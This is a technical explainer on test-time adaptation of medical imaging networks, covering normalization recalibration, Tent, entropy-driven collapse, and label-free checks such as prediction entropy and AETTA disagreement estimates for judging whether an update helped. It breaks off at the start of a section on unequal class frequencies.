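# Checking without labels whether test-time recalibration helped a deployed imaging model

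## Recomputing normalization statistics at a new site

Test-time adaptation is any change to a trained machine-learning model that uses only the unlabeled data on which the model is about to work. In medical imaging the usual occasion is a new hospital. A neural network that learned from one hospital's scans often loses accuracy on another's because scanners and acquisition protocols differ. Karani, Erdil and colleagues (2020), in *Test-time adaptable neural networks for robust medical image segmentation*, describe the typical difference as a change in image intensities and in the contrast between tissues. Many imaging networks contain layers that standardize their inputs with stored means and variances. Recalibration, the simplest kind of test-time adaptation, recomputes those means and variances on unlabeled scans from the new site and leaves the rest of the network alone. (Elsewhere in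 machine learning the same word refers to correcting predicted probabilities, which is a separate subject.)

Normalization statistics are easy to recompute, but it is hard to tell whether doing so helped. A hospital with expert labels could run the unadapted model (the network as delivered) and the adapted model on the same local scans and compare their scores. Often the labels do not exist or arrive too late. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) surveys ways to estimate a classifier's accuracy in this situation. The hospital must then rely on a label-free signal, a number computed only from images and predictions.

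The models perform either classification or segmentation. Classification assigns a label to a whole image, such as "fatty liver" or "no fatty liver". Segmentation labels every pixel, or every voxel of a three-dimensional scan, producing a mask that outlines an organ or a tumor. The common score for a mask is Dice, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference masks, divided by the sum of their sizes. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. If the model marks 80 pixels, the expert marks 100 and they share 72, Dice is 144/180, or 0.8.

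AUROC is the common metric for classifiers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a model gives two diseased patients scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients scores of 0.5 and 0.2, the diseased patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC can also measure how well a label-free signal separates harmful updates from the others, with harmful updates as the positive cases.

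### Batch normalization, and one channel worked through

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the standardizing layer as a way to speed up training. An imaging network turns a scan into a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers that records how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Batch normalization treats every channel separately and replaces each value x with

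y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the layer recomputes μ and σ² for each batch, over all images and all grid positions. In use, the layer switches to fixed values gathered during training, because Ioffe and Szegedy wanted the output for an image to depend on that image alone. *Adapting Off-the-Shelf Source Segmenter for Target Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) adds the practical reason that the input at test time is usually a single scan, so there is no batch to average over.

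In a simple example, one channel has a training mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 0. Liver pixels have the value 130 and the surrounding tissue 90, so the layer outputs 1.5 and −0.5, and a later layer classifies positive values as liver. A new scanner turns every x into 1.5x + 30, which makes liver 225 and the surrounding tissue 165. With the stored statistics, the outputs become 6.25 and 3.25, so the network marks both as liver. On the new scans, the channel's mean is 1.5 × 100 + 30 = 180 and its standard deviation is 1.5 × 20 = 30. Normalizing with these values gives (225 − 180)/30 = 1.5 for liver and (165 − 180)/30 = −0.5 for the surrounding tissue, the same outputs as before.

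Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that recomputing the statistics exactly cancels any such rescaling and shift of a channel. A real scanner alters the input pixels, and after several nonlinear layers the change is rarely a simple rescaling and shift, so in practice the correction is approximate.

*Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) proposed recomputing normalization statistics on data from the new domain, a method it called AdaBN. The method assumes that a network's weights learn "task knowledge" while its normalization statistics learn "domain knowledge", as *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) puts it. *A Lifelong Learning Approach to Brain MR Segmentation Across Scanners and Protocols* (2018) applied a version of the idea to medical imaging,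 giving each scanner or protocol its own batch-normalization layers and sharing the other weights.

### When the batch differs in content

If the new batch contains more liver than the training scans did, the mean of a channel that responds to liver rises even if the scanner is the same. Recalibration subtracts that rise too, which removes part of the signal that later layers use to detect liver.

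Burns and Steinhardt (2021) give a simple example in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*. Two equally common classes have feature values centered on −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier has its threshold at zero. At the new site, seven eighths of the cases belong to the −2 class, so the overall mean falls to −1.5. Recalibration moves that mean back to zero, which shifts the common class's center to −0.5, near the threshold, and raises its error rate from about 2% to about 31%.

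Real networks fail in the same way. In an extreme case, Vianna and colleagues recalibrated a classifier of small photographs on batches drawn from a single class, and its accuracy fell by 75.1 percentage points from 95.0%. In a more realistic test, they trained a fatty-liver classifier on 7,529 ultrasound images from one hospital, 84% of which showed fatty liver, and applied it to 550 images from another, where the figure was 69%. The recalibrated model performed as well as or better than the unadapted one, so a moderate change in the mix of patients does not necessarily make recalibration harmful.

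The statistics pool all positions in the image, so they also depend on how the picture is framed. Burns and Steinhardt blacked out a wide border around each photograph, leaving a quarter of it visible. The unadapted model scored 65.0% and the recalibrated one 52.5%. Recalibration could also hurt a model at a hospital that pads its scans with a wider black margin. Small batches add noise to the estimates. In microscope images of cells, *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) found severe losses for every method that updates normalization statistics when batches held as few as eight images.

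### Tent, and adapting with or without a reset

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) goes beyond recalibration. After recomputing μ and σ², it adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p that the model gives to the possible answers. For a pixel with two possible labels, it is 0.69 at 50:50, 0.33 at 90:10 and 0.06 at 99:1 (with natural logarithms).

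For each batch, Tent estimates the normalization statistics during the forward pass, makes its predictions, and then takes one gradient step on the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters. Because the step comes after the predictions, it affects only the next batch. Optimizing a single prediction would have a trivial solution, which is to assign all probability to the most likely answer, so Tent optimizes shared parameters over a whole batch.

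The extra step often helps. On CIFAR-10 photographs with the highest level of artificial corruption, Wang and colleagues report an error of 40.8% for the unadapted model, 17.3% after recalibration and 14.3% with Tent. But when they moved a model from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes the model more certain of its answers without checking that they are right.

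These methods can adapt a model continually or episodically. In continual adaptation, changes carry over from batch to batch, so the model in use in March depends on everything it has processed since January. Episodic adaptation starts from the delivered weights for every case and takes a fixed number of steps on that case. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this episodic setting. Resetting the weights stops errors from accumulating, but it also produces a new adapted model for every case, each of which may be better or worse than the original. Without a reset, there is only one model to check, but the check goes out of date as the model changes.

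It is uncertain how quickly continual adaptation goes wrong. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran 256 consecutive batches of corrupted photographs without a reset and saw no collapse in recalibration, Tent or EATA, a variant of Tent that skips unreliable images. This is unsurprising for recalibration, because their version computed new statistics for each batch and carried nothing forward. The result is mildly reassuring for Tent and EATA, but the stream was much shorter than a year of hospital work.

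### Two ways to count errors

An update is harmful if the adapted model performs worse on the new site's data than the unadapted one, which is also how Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedAdaptAgent*, define a harmful replacement. A site that relies on a label-free signal accepts or rejects each update without knowing which kind it has. Researchers who do hold the labels can fill in the table afterwards. Here is an invented example with 100 updates:

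| | Adapted model as good or better | Adapted model worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal accepts | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Signal rejects | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Harm among accepted is the share of accepted updates that are harmful, here 20% (12 of 60). The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful updates that are accepted, here 40% (12 of 30). The 12 cases in the upper right are silent degradation, meaning the update is harmful but the signal scores it as neutral or as an improvement.

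Neither rate is enough alone. A signal that rejects everything has a missed-harm rate of zero, and it also throws away all 70 of the other updates, so the lower left cell deserves a look as well. Harm among accepted has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how common harm was to begin with. Write b for the share of all updates that are harmful, m for the missed-harm rate and a for the share of the other updates that the signal accepts. Then

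harm among accepted = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)·a)

In the example, b = 0.3, m = 0.4 and a = 48/70, so 20% of accepted updates are harmful. For the same signal, with m and a unchanged, that share falls to 6% if only 10% of all updates are harmful and rises to 47% if 60% are. A low share at one hospital is therefore weak evidence about another where adaptation is harmful more often.

### How often adaptation does harm

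An average gain can hide the cases where adaptation lowers accuracy. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested 75 combinations of corruption type and severity on photographs, with 10,000 images in each, and recalibration raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points on average. But recalibration, Tent and EATA each lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75. These losses clustered in mild corruptions, such as a slight change of brightness, where the unadapted model was already right at least 90% of the time.

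Recalibration has a worse record in medical segmentation. Unchecked recalibration lowered Dice on six of the ten transfers Gu and colleagues tried. In the 2026 cardiac study by Wang and colleagues, adaptation made 58.7% of cases worse, although mean Dice stayed the same.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods*. Their benchmark, MedSeg-TTA, covers twenty methods and seven imaging modalities. For each modality, they trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on one dataset and tested it on another with the same task but from different institutions or devices. The CT model, for example, was trained to outline livers on 131 scans from several institutions and tested on 20 scans from a French center. Every method started from the same trained network and had no access to the training data or labels. Five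 of the methods alter the input image, five align the network's internal features, five work on its outputs (including Tent), and five use prior knowledge, such as knowledge of anatomy.

The table gives mean Dice for the unadapted model and for Tent, and the number of methods with a lower mean Dice than the unadapted model. The MRI row averages three tumor regions.

| Modality and task | Test set | Unadapted | Tent | Methods below unadapted, of 20 |
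|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, liver | 20 scans | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0 |
| Ultrasound, thyroid nodule | 637 images | 0.481 | 0.555 | 1 |
| MRI, brain tumor | 60 cases | 0.594 | 0.648 | 2 |
| Chest X-ray, lungs | 138 images | 0.909 | 0.933 | 2 |
| Retinal images, glaucoma | 290 images | 0.895 | 0.902 | 4 |
| Dermoscopy, melanoma | 200 images | 0.853 | 0.856 | 11 |
| Histopathology, colorectal glands | 2,208 patches | 0.803 | 0.789 | 14 |

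Of the 140 means, 34 (about a quarter) are below the unadapted model's. Only fifteen of these losses exceed 0.01 Dice, but a hospital could not have avoided them by choosing a method with a good reputation. SmaRT raised ultrasound Dice from 0.481 to 0.796 but lowered histopathology Dice from 0.803 to 0.739.

These results loosely fit the pattern in photographs. The histopathology model's Dice score had fallen by only 0.03 on the new dataset, and most methods lowered it further. The CT model's score had fallen by 0.24, and no method made it worse. Chest X-ray fits less well, because the loss there was also small but only two methods did harm.

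The benchmark's twenty methods do not include plain recalibration, so it provides only indirect evidence from related methods. Tent, which tunes the scale and shift in normalization layers, performed worse than the unadapted model only on histopathology, a better record than most. GraTa, which also tunes the scale and shift, performed worse on histopathology and dermoscopy.

On CT, however, Tent and GraTa look better by Dice than by HD95, which Yu and colleagues also measured. HD95 is the 95th percentile of the distances between the predicted and reference boundaries, so lower is better. On the liver scans, Tent's HD95 rose from 13.91 to 23.10 even though its Dice improved, and GraTa's HD95 rose by nearly the same amount. An update can therefore help by one measure and harm by another, so a count of harmful updates applies only to the measure used to judge them.

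### Four families of label-free signal

Confidence signals, of which entropy is the best known, measure how confident the adapted model's predictions are. Disagreement signals compare several predictions for the same image, either from the model before and after adaptation or from repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off. AETTA uses repeated runs, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) lists it as a way to estimate an adapted model's accuracy. Shape signals indicate whether a predicted mask looks like a possible organ. For example, Karani and colleagues trained a second network to turn corrupted masks into plausible ones and measured how much it changed the predicted mask. Quality predictors estimate the Dice score itself, using scans from elsewhere that already have reference masks.

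## Prediction entropy: choosing the most confident model

The easiest label-free signal to compute is the model's confidence, measured by the prediction entropy that Tent minimizes. For one prediction with K possible answers, entropy ranges from 0 to log K, in nats if the logarithm is natural. For a batch, the signal is the mean entropy over all images or, in segmentation, over all pixels. A hospital would compute this mean for the unadapted and adapted models on the same scans and keep the model with the lower value.

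Wang and colleagues give two reasons in the Tent paper to expect this to work. On corrupted photographs from 100 classes, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and heavier corruption raised both entropy and loss (the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability). *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that the photographs a network classified correctly had a mean entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. In medical imaging, *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) still defends entropy as a stand-in for test error on these grounds.

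These observations are of one model on different images, whereas the hospital is comparing different models on the same images. One result in the Tent paper is closer to the hospital's comparison. Wang and colleagues plotted the change in entropy after adaptation against the change in loss for 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. Entropy and loss both fell for most combinations, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22 (1 would mean that they put the combinations in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated), so the change in entropy was a weak guide to which updates helped.

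### How entropy and accuracy can fall together

Suppose a pixel belongs to a lesion and the unadapted model gives "lesion" a probability of 0.6. The prediction is correct, and its entropy is 0.673 nats. After adaptation, the model gives "background" a probability of 0.9. Entropy falls to 0.325 nats, which looks like an improvement, but the prediction is now wrong. Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, so a confident error scores as well as an equally confident correct answer.

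Tent adjusts parameters that all predictions share, which can make matters worse when one class fills most of the image. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple model in which adaptation adds the same number b to every pixel's logit. The logit is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of lesion, so it is positive for lesion and negative for background.

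Suppose a model correctly classifies 900 background pixels and 100 lesion pixels, each with a probability of 0.6. Their logits are −0.405 for background and +0.405 for lesion. Lowering b makes the model more certain about the background pixels and less certain about the lesion pixels. At the start, each pixel has an equally strong effect on the entropy gradient, so the more numerous background pixels cause b to fall. As the lesion pixels approach 50:50, their opposing gradient shrinks to zero. Once b falls below −0.405, the model labels them background, and their gradient then pushes b down too.

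When b reaches −1.79, the model gives background a probability of 0.9 at the background pixels and 0.8 at the lesion pixels. Mean entropy has fallen from 0.673 to 0.343, but pixel accuracy has also fallen, from 100% to 90%, and the lesion's Dice score has fallen from 1 to 0.

Wang and colleagues prove that in this model gradient descent always ends with an all-background mask if background is in the majority and the pixels start at no more than about 68% confidence. Real networks do not shift every logit equally, so the theorem shows how the failure can happen but not how often. Their experiments used a vision-language model, which segments whatever a text prompt names. On images of skin lesions, entropy minimization lowered Dice from 0.486 to 0.427 when it adapted the normalization layers and to 0.006 when it adapted the prompt. On everyday photographs, where foreground and background were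 more balanced, adapting the normalization layers improved the results.

### Collapse to a single class

Collapse is the end point of this process, where the model gives the same answer for every input. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trace it to a skew in the model's predictions that exists before adaptation starts. A new scanner or stain moves some images of one class across the network's fixed decision boundary, so the model overpredicts the other class. Entropy minimization then pulls the images predicted as that class closer together, including the misclassified ones, and draws in more of the ambiguous cases.

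A classifier was trained on tissue patches from one hospital in the Camelyon dataset and adapted to others. At one new hospital, where 49.8% of patches were normal, the model classified 62.8% as normal before adaptation and 52.4% after. At another, where 49.6% were normal, it classified 85.0% as normal before adaptation and 100% after. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, fell there from about 64% to 50%, the score of any model that classifies every patch as normal.

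Tent raised mean balanced accuracy on Camelyon from 87.4% to 87.9%, but this average hides a fall to chance on a substantial fraction of the 20 hospital pairs. Mean AUROC fell from 97.0% to 93.9%. Nielen and colleagues also warn that a running average of accuracy can look acceptable even when the model collapses late, so they scored the final model on patches it had not adapted to.

A collapsed model is unlikely to recover by itself. The entropy gradient shrinks toward zero as predictions become certain, including when they are wrong.

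Guha Majumdar and Saha's 256-batch run showed that collapse is not inevitable. In their study, Tent also gave a larger average gain than recalibration or EATA, and its advantage was greatest on the noisiest images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that severe shifts cause collapse. One possible explanation is that their Tent first recomputed batch-normalization statistics, which may have removed much of the skew. The Camelyon networks had no such statistics to recompute.

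### The circularity objection

Entropy is a particularly poor check on Tent because Tent minimizes entropy, so the mean will normally fall whether the update helps or harms. A hospital using this check would accept nearly all harmful updates and nearly all the others, which puts both m and a in the earlier formula close to 1. The share of accepted updates that are harmful is then close to b, the share of all updates that are harmful, so the hospital learns almost nothing from the check.

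Choosing among several adapted models makes this worse. The model with the lowest entropy tends to be the one adapted furthest toward minimizing it, and it may well have collapsed. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) matches the distribution of entropy on a stream rather than pushing entropy ever lower.

Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested selection by entropy directly, on natural images. They took seven adaptation methods and five datasets. Most of the methods have settings, such as the learning rate, that strongly affect the result, and researchers had often tuned them in ways that a real user could not. Cygert and colleagues ran 8 combinations of learning rate and momentum for each method that needed tuning, plus 8 more for two methods with extra settings. They then compared several rules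 for picking one:

- the lowest entropy during adaptation;
- the best consistency between predictions for an image and for altered copies of it;
- the highest neighborhood density, which measures how closely images with similar predictions sit together in the network's features;
- the highest accuracy on labeled data from the original domain (source accuracy);
- the highest accuracy on 100 randomly chosen, labeled test images.

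For reference, they also picked the best setting using all the test labels. The table gives Tent's accuracy in percent under most of these rules.

| Dataset | Unadapted | Lowest entropy | Neighborhood density | Source accuracy | 100 labels | All test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100-C | 53.55 | 5.32 | 40.78 | 59.93 | 59.17 | 60.16 |
| ImageNet-C | 17.97 | 1.52 | 27.97 | 27.98 | 30.29 | 31.37 |
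| DomainNet-126 | 54.71 | 8.21 | 49.91 | 49.92 | 52.04 | 52.24 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.17 | 11.01 | 36.51 | 37.43 | 38.40 | 38.92 |
| ImageNetV2 | 58.72 | 55.82 | 57.41 | 58.69 | 57.69 | 58.89 |

On CIFAR100-C, choosing the setting with the lowest prediction entropy gave Tent 5.32% accuracy, 48 points below the unadapted model. The median setting would have given 54.46%. On all five datasets, the entropy rule did worse than the other rules in the table and worse than no adaptation.

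Results from the other methods suggest that circularity is a large part of the problem. AdaContrast trains the model to make consistent predictions on altered copies of an image and does not minimize entropy. On CIFAR100-C, the entropy rule gave it 63.69%, close to its best of 64.43%, while the consistency rule gave it 37.97%. For Tent, the consistency rule did well instead, with 59.56%. MEMO minimizes entropy but resets the model after every image, so errors cannot build up, and the entropy rule lost only a quarter of a point.

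Entropy can be an unreliable selection rule even when the adaptation method does not minimize it. RMT-SF, for example, does not use entropy minimization as its objective. The entropy rule nearly matched RMT-SF's best result on CIFAR100-C but fell more than six points short on DomainNet-126.

Tent's result also depended on the amount of adaptation. The 5.32% comes from batches of ten images. With batches of 128, the entropy rule gave 66.10%, close to the best possible 67.59%. With batches of ten and a stream ten times as long, it gave 1.90%. Large batches probably help because they mean fewer updates over the same images, so fewer of the candidate settings lead to collapse.

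Cygert and colleagues conclude that only selection rules with some supervision, from a few test labels or from the original training data, worked consistently. Choosing by entropy matched or beat choosing with 100 test labels in only five of 30 comparisons. On ImageNetV2, however, choosing with the labels led to a Tent setting about one point worse than the unadapted model. Labels would also take more work to obtain for segmentation, because each one is a mask that an expert has to draw.

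In this study, the rules chose only among adapted models, so a hospital using them the same way could not choose to leave its model unadapted. That would have been the right choice for Tent on DomainNet-126, where even Tent's best setting scored below the unadapted model.

### When lower entropy does go with higher accuracy

Entropy minimization often helps a model at first and later harms it. To find out why, Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 iterations on several sets of corrupted photographs. They tracked how tightly the network's embeddings (the internal representations from which it makes its predictions) clustered and how far the clusters lay from the average embeddings of the training classes.

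Accuracy rose at first and later fell. The clusters tightened in both phases, in more than 98% of cases. While accuracy was rising, tighter clusters went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.70). During the decline, distance mattered instead, and accuracy fell more when the clusters had drifted further from the training classes (a correlation of −0.79).

Falling entropy is informative only early in recalibration, while the embeddings stay near those of the training data. The number of iterations before it stops being informative varied from dataset to dataset, so a hospital cannot set a safe limit in advance. Measuring how far the embeddings have drifted would help, but it requires the training images, which the hospital may not have.

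Another experiment by Press and colleagues weakens the original argument for entropy. They removed every image the model had initially classified correctly, 45% of the set, and adapted on the rest. Accuracy on held-out images still rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they adapted on everything. So the early gains do not depend much on the model becoming surer of answers it already had right.

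### Entropy on medical scans

Medical networks can have very low entropy even before adaptation. *Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) compares two networks that outline brain tumors. For the enhancing part of the tumor, one had near-zero entropy on every patient, including those where its Dice score was below 0.6. The other network's entropy rose with its error. A hospital would therefore need labels to know whether entropy reveals bad masks for its own network.

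Averaging entropy over a whole image adds to the problem. In the 2026 cardiac study, Wang and colleagues included a version of EATA that skips any slice with a mean entropy above 0.45. It skipped none of the 2,434 cardiac slices, because the highest mean entropy was about 0.02, or 1/22 of the threshold. This is likely because most of a heart scan is easy background, which keeps the mean low even when the edges of the heart are uncertain. A threshold borrowed from photographs is therefore useless here, and even a large change at the organ's boundary would barely move the mean.

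Adaptation can also change confidence without a matching change in accuracy. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent tripled calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, on noisy photographs. The gap grew steadily during adaptation because the model became overconfident. These results test entropy only indirectly. Gu and colleagues tested minimum-entropy selection itself on ten medical transfers.

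### Does the objection apply to recalibration?

Recalibration alone does not minimize any objective, so entropy can rise or fall. The strict circularity objection therefore does not apply, and a change in entropy could provide information about the update.

In the earlier example of a changed patient mix, recalibration moved the center of the common class from −2 to −0.5, close to the threshold. If the classifier outputs the correct probabilities for its training data, its confidence at that center drops from above 99.9% to 88%. Entropy rises from 0.003 to 0.37, which would correctly flag the update as harmful.

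In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recomputed the batch normalization statistics on ordinary photographs from a newly collected test set. Accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.32%, while calibration error improved from 0.085 to 0.065. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from roughly 70% to 65%, so entropy probably rose and would have correctly signalled the drop in accuracy.

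However, recalibration made the same type of network more accurate and slightly less confident on corrupted photographs. A rule that requires lower entropy could have rejected this helpful update, because a model that is confidently wrong before adaptation should become less certain as it improves.

*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) reports that recalibration harmed performance on medical images, but it does not test entropy. Averaged over five networks and two tissue datasets, recalibration lowered AUROC by 0.016 and raised calibration error by 0.010, while Tent left both almost unchanged. Three of the five networks were transformers, which have little or no batch normalization to recompute, so the harm to the two convolutional networks was probably larger than these averages. Calibration error can rise because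 a model is overconfident or underconfident, so these figures do not show whether entropy would have detected the harm.

The circularity can also return if a hospital recalibrates in several ways, with different batches of scans or different blends of old and new statistics, and keeps the version with the lowest entropy. That selection is itself a way of minimizing entropy. Choosing among a handful of candidates optimizes entropy much less strongly than thousands of gradient steps do, but it still favors a version that is confident and wrong over one that is right but less confident.

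## Estimating accuracy from disagreement between predictions

Under certain conditions, the share of unlabeled images on which two models disagree equals their error rate. When these conditions hold, a hospital could estimate the accuracy of its unadapted and adapted models in percentage points and keep the better one.

### Why disagreement can equal error

Two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of images can disagree on anywhere from 0% of the images, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same image. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that in practice the disagreement rate was close to the error rate. They trained pairs of networks on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the images. In one experiment, networks with different starting weights had an average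 error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images.

Their explanation relies on calibration. A collection of networks, trained identically except for their random seeds, is calibrated if, among the images that a fraction q of the networks call diseased, a fraction q are diseased. Two networks drawn at random disagree on such an image with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, or 2q(1 − q). A random network is wrong on the diseased images (a fraction q) with probability 1 − q and on the healthy ones (a fraction 1 − q) with probability q, so its average error is also 2q(1 − q). If the networks are calibrated, the rate at which two of them disagree therefore estimates their error rate without an expert's labels.

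If q is 0.9, disagreement and error are both 18%. But if only 60% of those images are diseased, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42%, while disagreement stays at 18%.

A hospital cannot check calibration without labels, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds images from another collection. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, and on both datasets it got worse as disagreement rose, which is when a hospital would most need the accuracy estimate.

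Kirsch and Gal also show that expected disagreement equals the error that the collection of networks predicts for itself, 1 − Σp², where p is the share of networks voting for each class. This quantity behaves much like entropy, so disagreement also misses errors on which all the networks agree. Its advantage is that the other networks may outvote an overconfident one.

In practice, disagreement can work better than the theory guarantees. In Kirsch and Gal's tests, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on a large photograph collection, disagreement roughly matched error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when those trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

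### AETTA: a model compared with dropout versions of itself

A hospital usually receives one network rather than a collection. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, obtain the extra predictions from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. For each batch, AETTA works as follows:

1. Run the adapted model normally and record its answers.
2. Run it ten more times with dropout, and compute D, the share of dropout answers that differ from the normal ones.
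3. Average the predicted probabilities over all the images and dropout runs, and compute H, the entropy of this average prediction.
4. Multiply D by a correction that grows as H falls.

With K possible classes, the formula is

estimated error = D · (H / log K)^(−3)

The correction is for models that are collapsing. As their predictions concentrate in a few classes, the dropout versions agree on the same wrong answers, so D is too low. If the predictions are spread evenly over the classes, H equals log K and the factor is 1. If D is 0.20 and the entropy ratio H / log K is 0.8, the factor is 1.95 and the estimated error is 0.39, so the estimated accuracy is 61%.

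H is the entropy of the average prediction, whereas Tent minimizes the entropy of individual predictions. A two-class model that confidently assigns half the images to each class has low entropy on every image but the highest possible H. Collapse lowers both entropies, and AETTA lowers its accuracy estimate when H is low.

The theory behind the formula requires dropout versions to behave like independently trained networks, although they share nearly all their weights. It also subtracts a term from the corrected disagreement. Lee and colleagues omit this term because they cannot estimate it without labels. The term is never negative, so omitting it can only raise the estimated error. The exponent of 3 is an empirical choice.

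### How close the estimates came

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA on corrupted photographs from three benchmarks with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. They used 15 types of corruption at the highest severity, batches of 64 images and six adaptation methods. Among these methods, SAR, like EATA, skips unreliable images. CoTTA restores some of the original weights at random, and RoTTA and SoTTA adapt on a small memory of selected images. The model adapted to each corruption separately in one setting and to all 15 in a row in the other.

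The table gives the mean absolute error of AETTA's accuracy estimates, in percentage points. The last column shows the lowest average error among three label-free alternatives: the model's mean confidence, its agreement with its own previous state, and its agreement with the unadapted model on slightly altered images.

| Benchmark | Corruptions | Tent | EATA | SAR | CoTTA | RoTTA | SoTTA | Average | Best alternative |
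|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | separate | 4.00 | 3.87 | 3.89 | 6.83 | 6.44 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 6.37 |
| CIFAR100-C | separate | 6.89 | 20.15 | 6.54 | 6.05 | 6.88 | 5.29 | 8.63 | 19.91 |
| ImageNet-C | separate | 6.14 | 6.48 | 6.43 | 6.02 | 14.82 | 17.40 | 9.55 | 15.45 |
| CIFAR10-C | in a row | 9.05 | 7.13 | 3.89 | 5.82 | 5.36 | 4.73 | 6.00 | 15.27 |
| CIFAR100-C | in a row | 5.85 | 4.18 | 6.67 | 6.55 | 5.86 | 5.32 | 5.74 | 17.16 |
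| ImageNet-C | in a row | 5.66 | 6.73 | 6.68 | 5.98 | 11.19 | 19.22 | 9.24 | 15.18 |

AETTA had the lowest average error in every row. Its worst result was for EATA on separate CIFAR100-C corruptions, where its estimate was off by 20.15 points, while the estimate from comparison with the unadapted model was off by only 8.22.

EATA had probably partly collapsed in that test. Agreement between the model and its previous state overestimated accuracy by about 72 points, so the true accuracy was probably below 30%. When the corruptions came in a row, EATA's accuracy was about 6% or less by the same calculation, and AETTA's estimate was off by only 4.18 points. AETTA seems to handle a complete collapse better than a partial one, although a fixed estimate of zero would also have been close for the complete collapse.

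The large errors for RoTTA and SoTTA on ImageNet-C grew to 28.28 and 36.90 points when Lee and colleagues used a bigger network on separate corruptions. Batch size may be part of the reason. A batch of 64 images can cover at most 64 of the 1,000 classes, so even a model that confidently and correctly gives each image a different class has an entropy ratio of only log 64 / log 1,000, or 0.60. The correction then multiplies the model's disagreement by 4.6.

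An average error of 5 to 10 points is large compared with many of the changes a hospital would want to detect. In the study by Nado and colleagues, for example, recalibration lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 3.7 points. If AETTA's errors for the unadapted and adapted models were similar, they would partly cancel in the comparison. But Lee and colleagues tested AETTA only on adapted models, and they did not count how many harmful updates it would accept.

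Disagreement between the adapted and unadapted models measures how much the answers changed, not which answers are right, so comparing the two models directly would not show whether adaptation helped.

### Resetting a model when its estimated accuracy falls

Lee and colleagues also used AETTA to decide when to discard an adapted model and return to the delivered weights. Their rule resets the model if its last five accuracy estimates are lower than the five before them, or if an estimate falls below a fixed threshold such as 20%.

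Accuracy rose by an average of 11.73 percentage points across the six methods compared with never resetting. Resetting whenever the type of corruption changed raised it by 8.74 points, but a real user would not know when those changes happened.

Nearly all of the gain came from Tent (36.79 points) and EATA (48.64 points), which had both been failing. CoTTA gained 1.64 points, while SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA lost 5.66, 6.03 and 4.97, presumably because false alarms triggered resets that discarded useful adaptation. For EATA, resetting after every batch worked better than AETTA's rule, gaining 51.28 points without needing an accuracy estimate. The rule therefore helps methods that are prone to collapse but harms stable ones, so a hospital would have to know which kind it uses.

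### What happens when the classes are unequal

AETTA's correction treats an even spread of predictions across classes as a sign that the model is working properly. That suits these benchmarks, whose classes are equally common, but in medical screening most patients do not have the disease. The following figures are calculated from AETTA's formula, not measured in a test, and assume two classes and a model that is confident in its answers.

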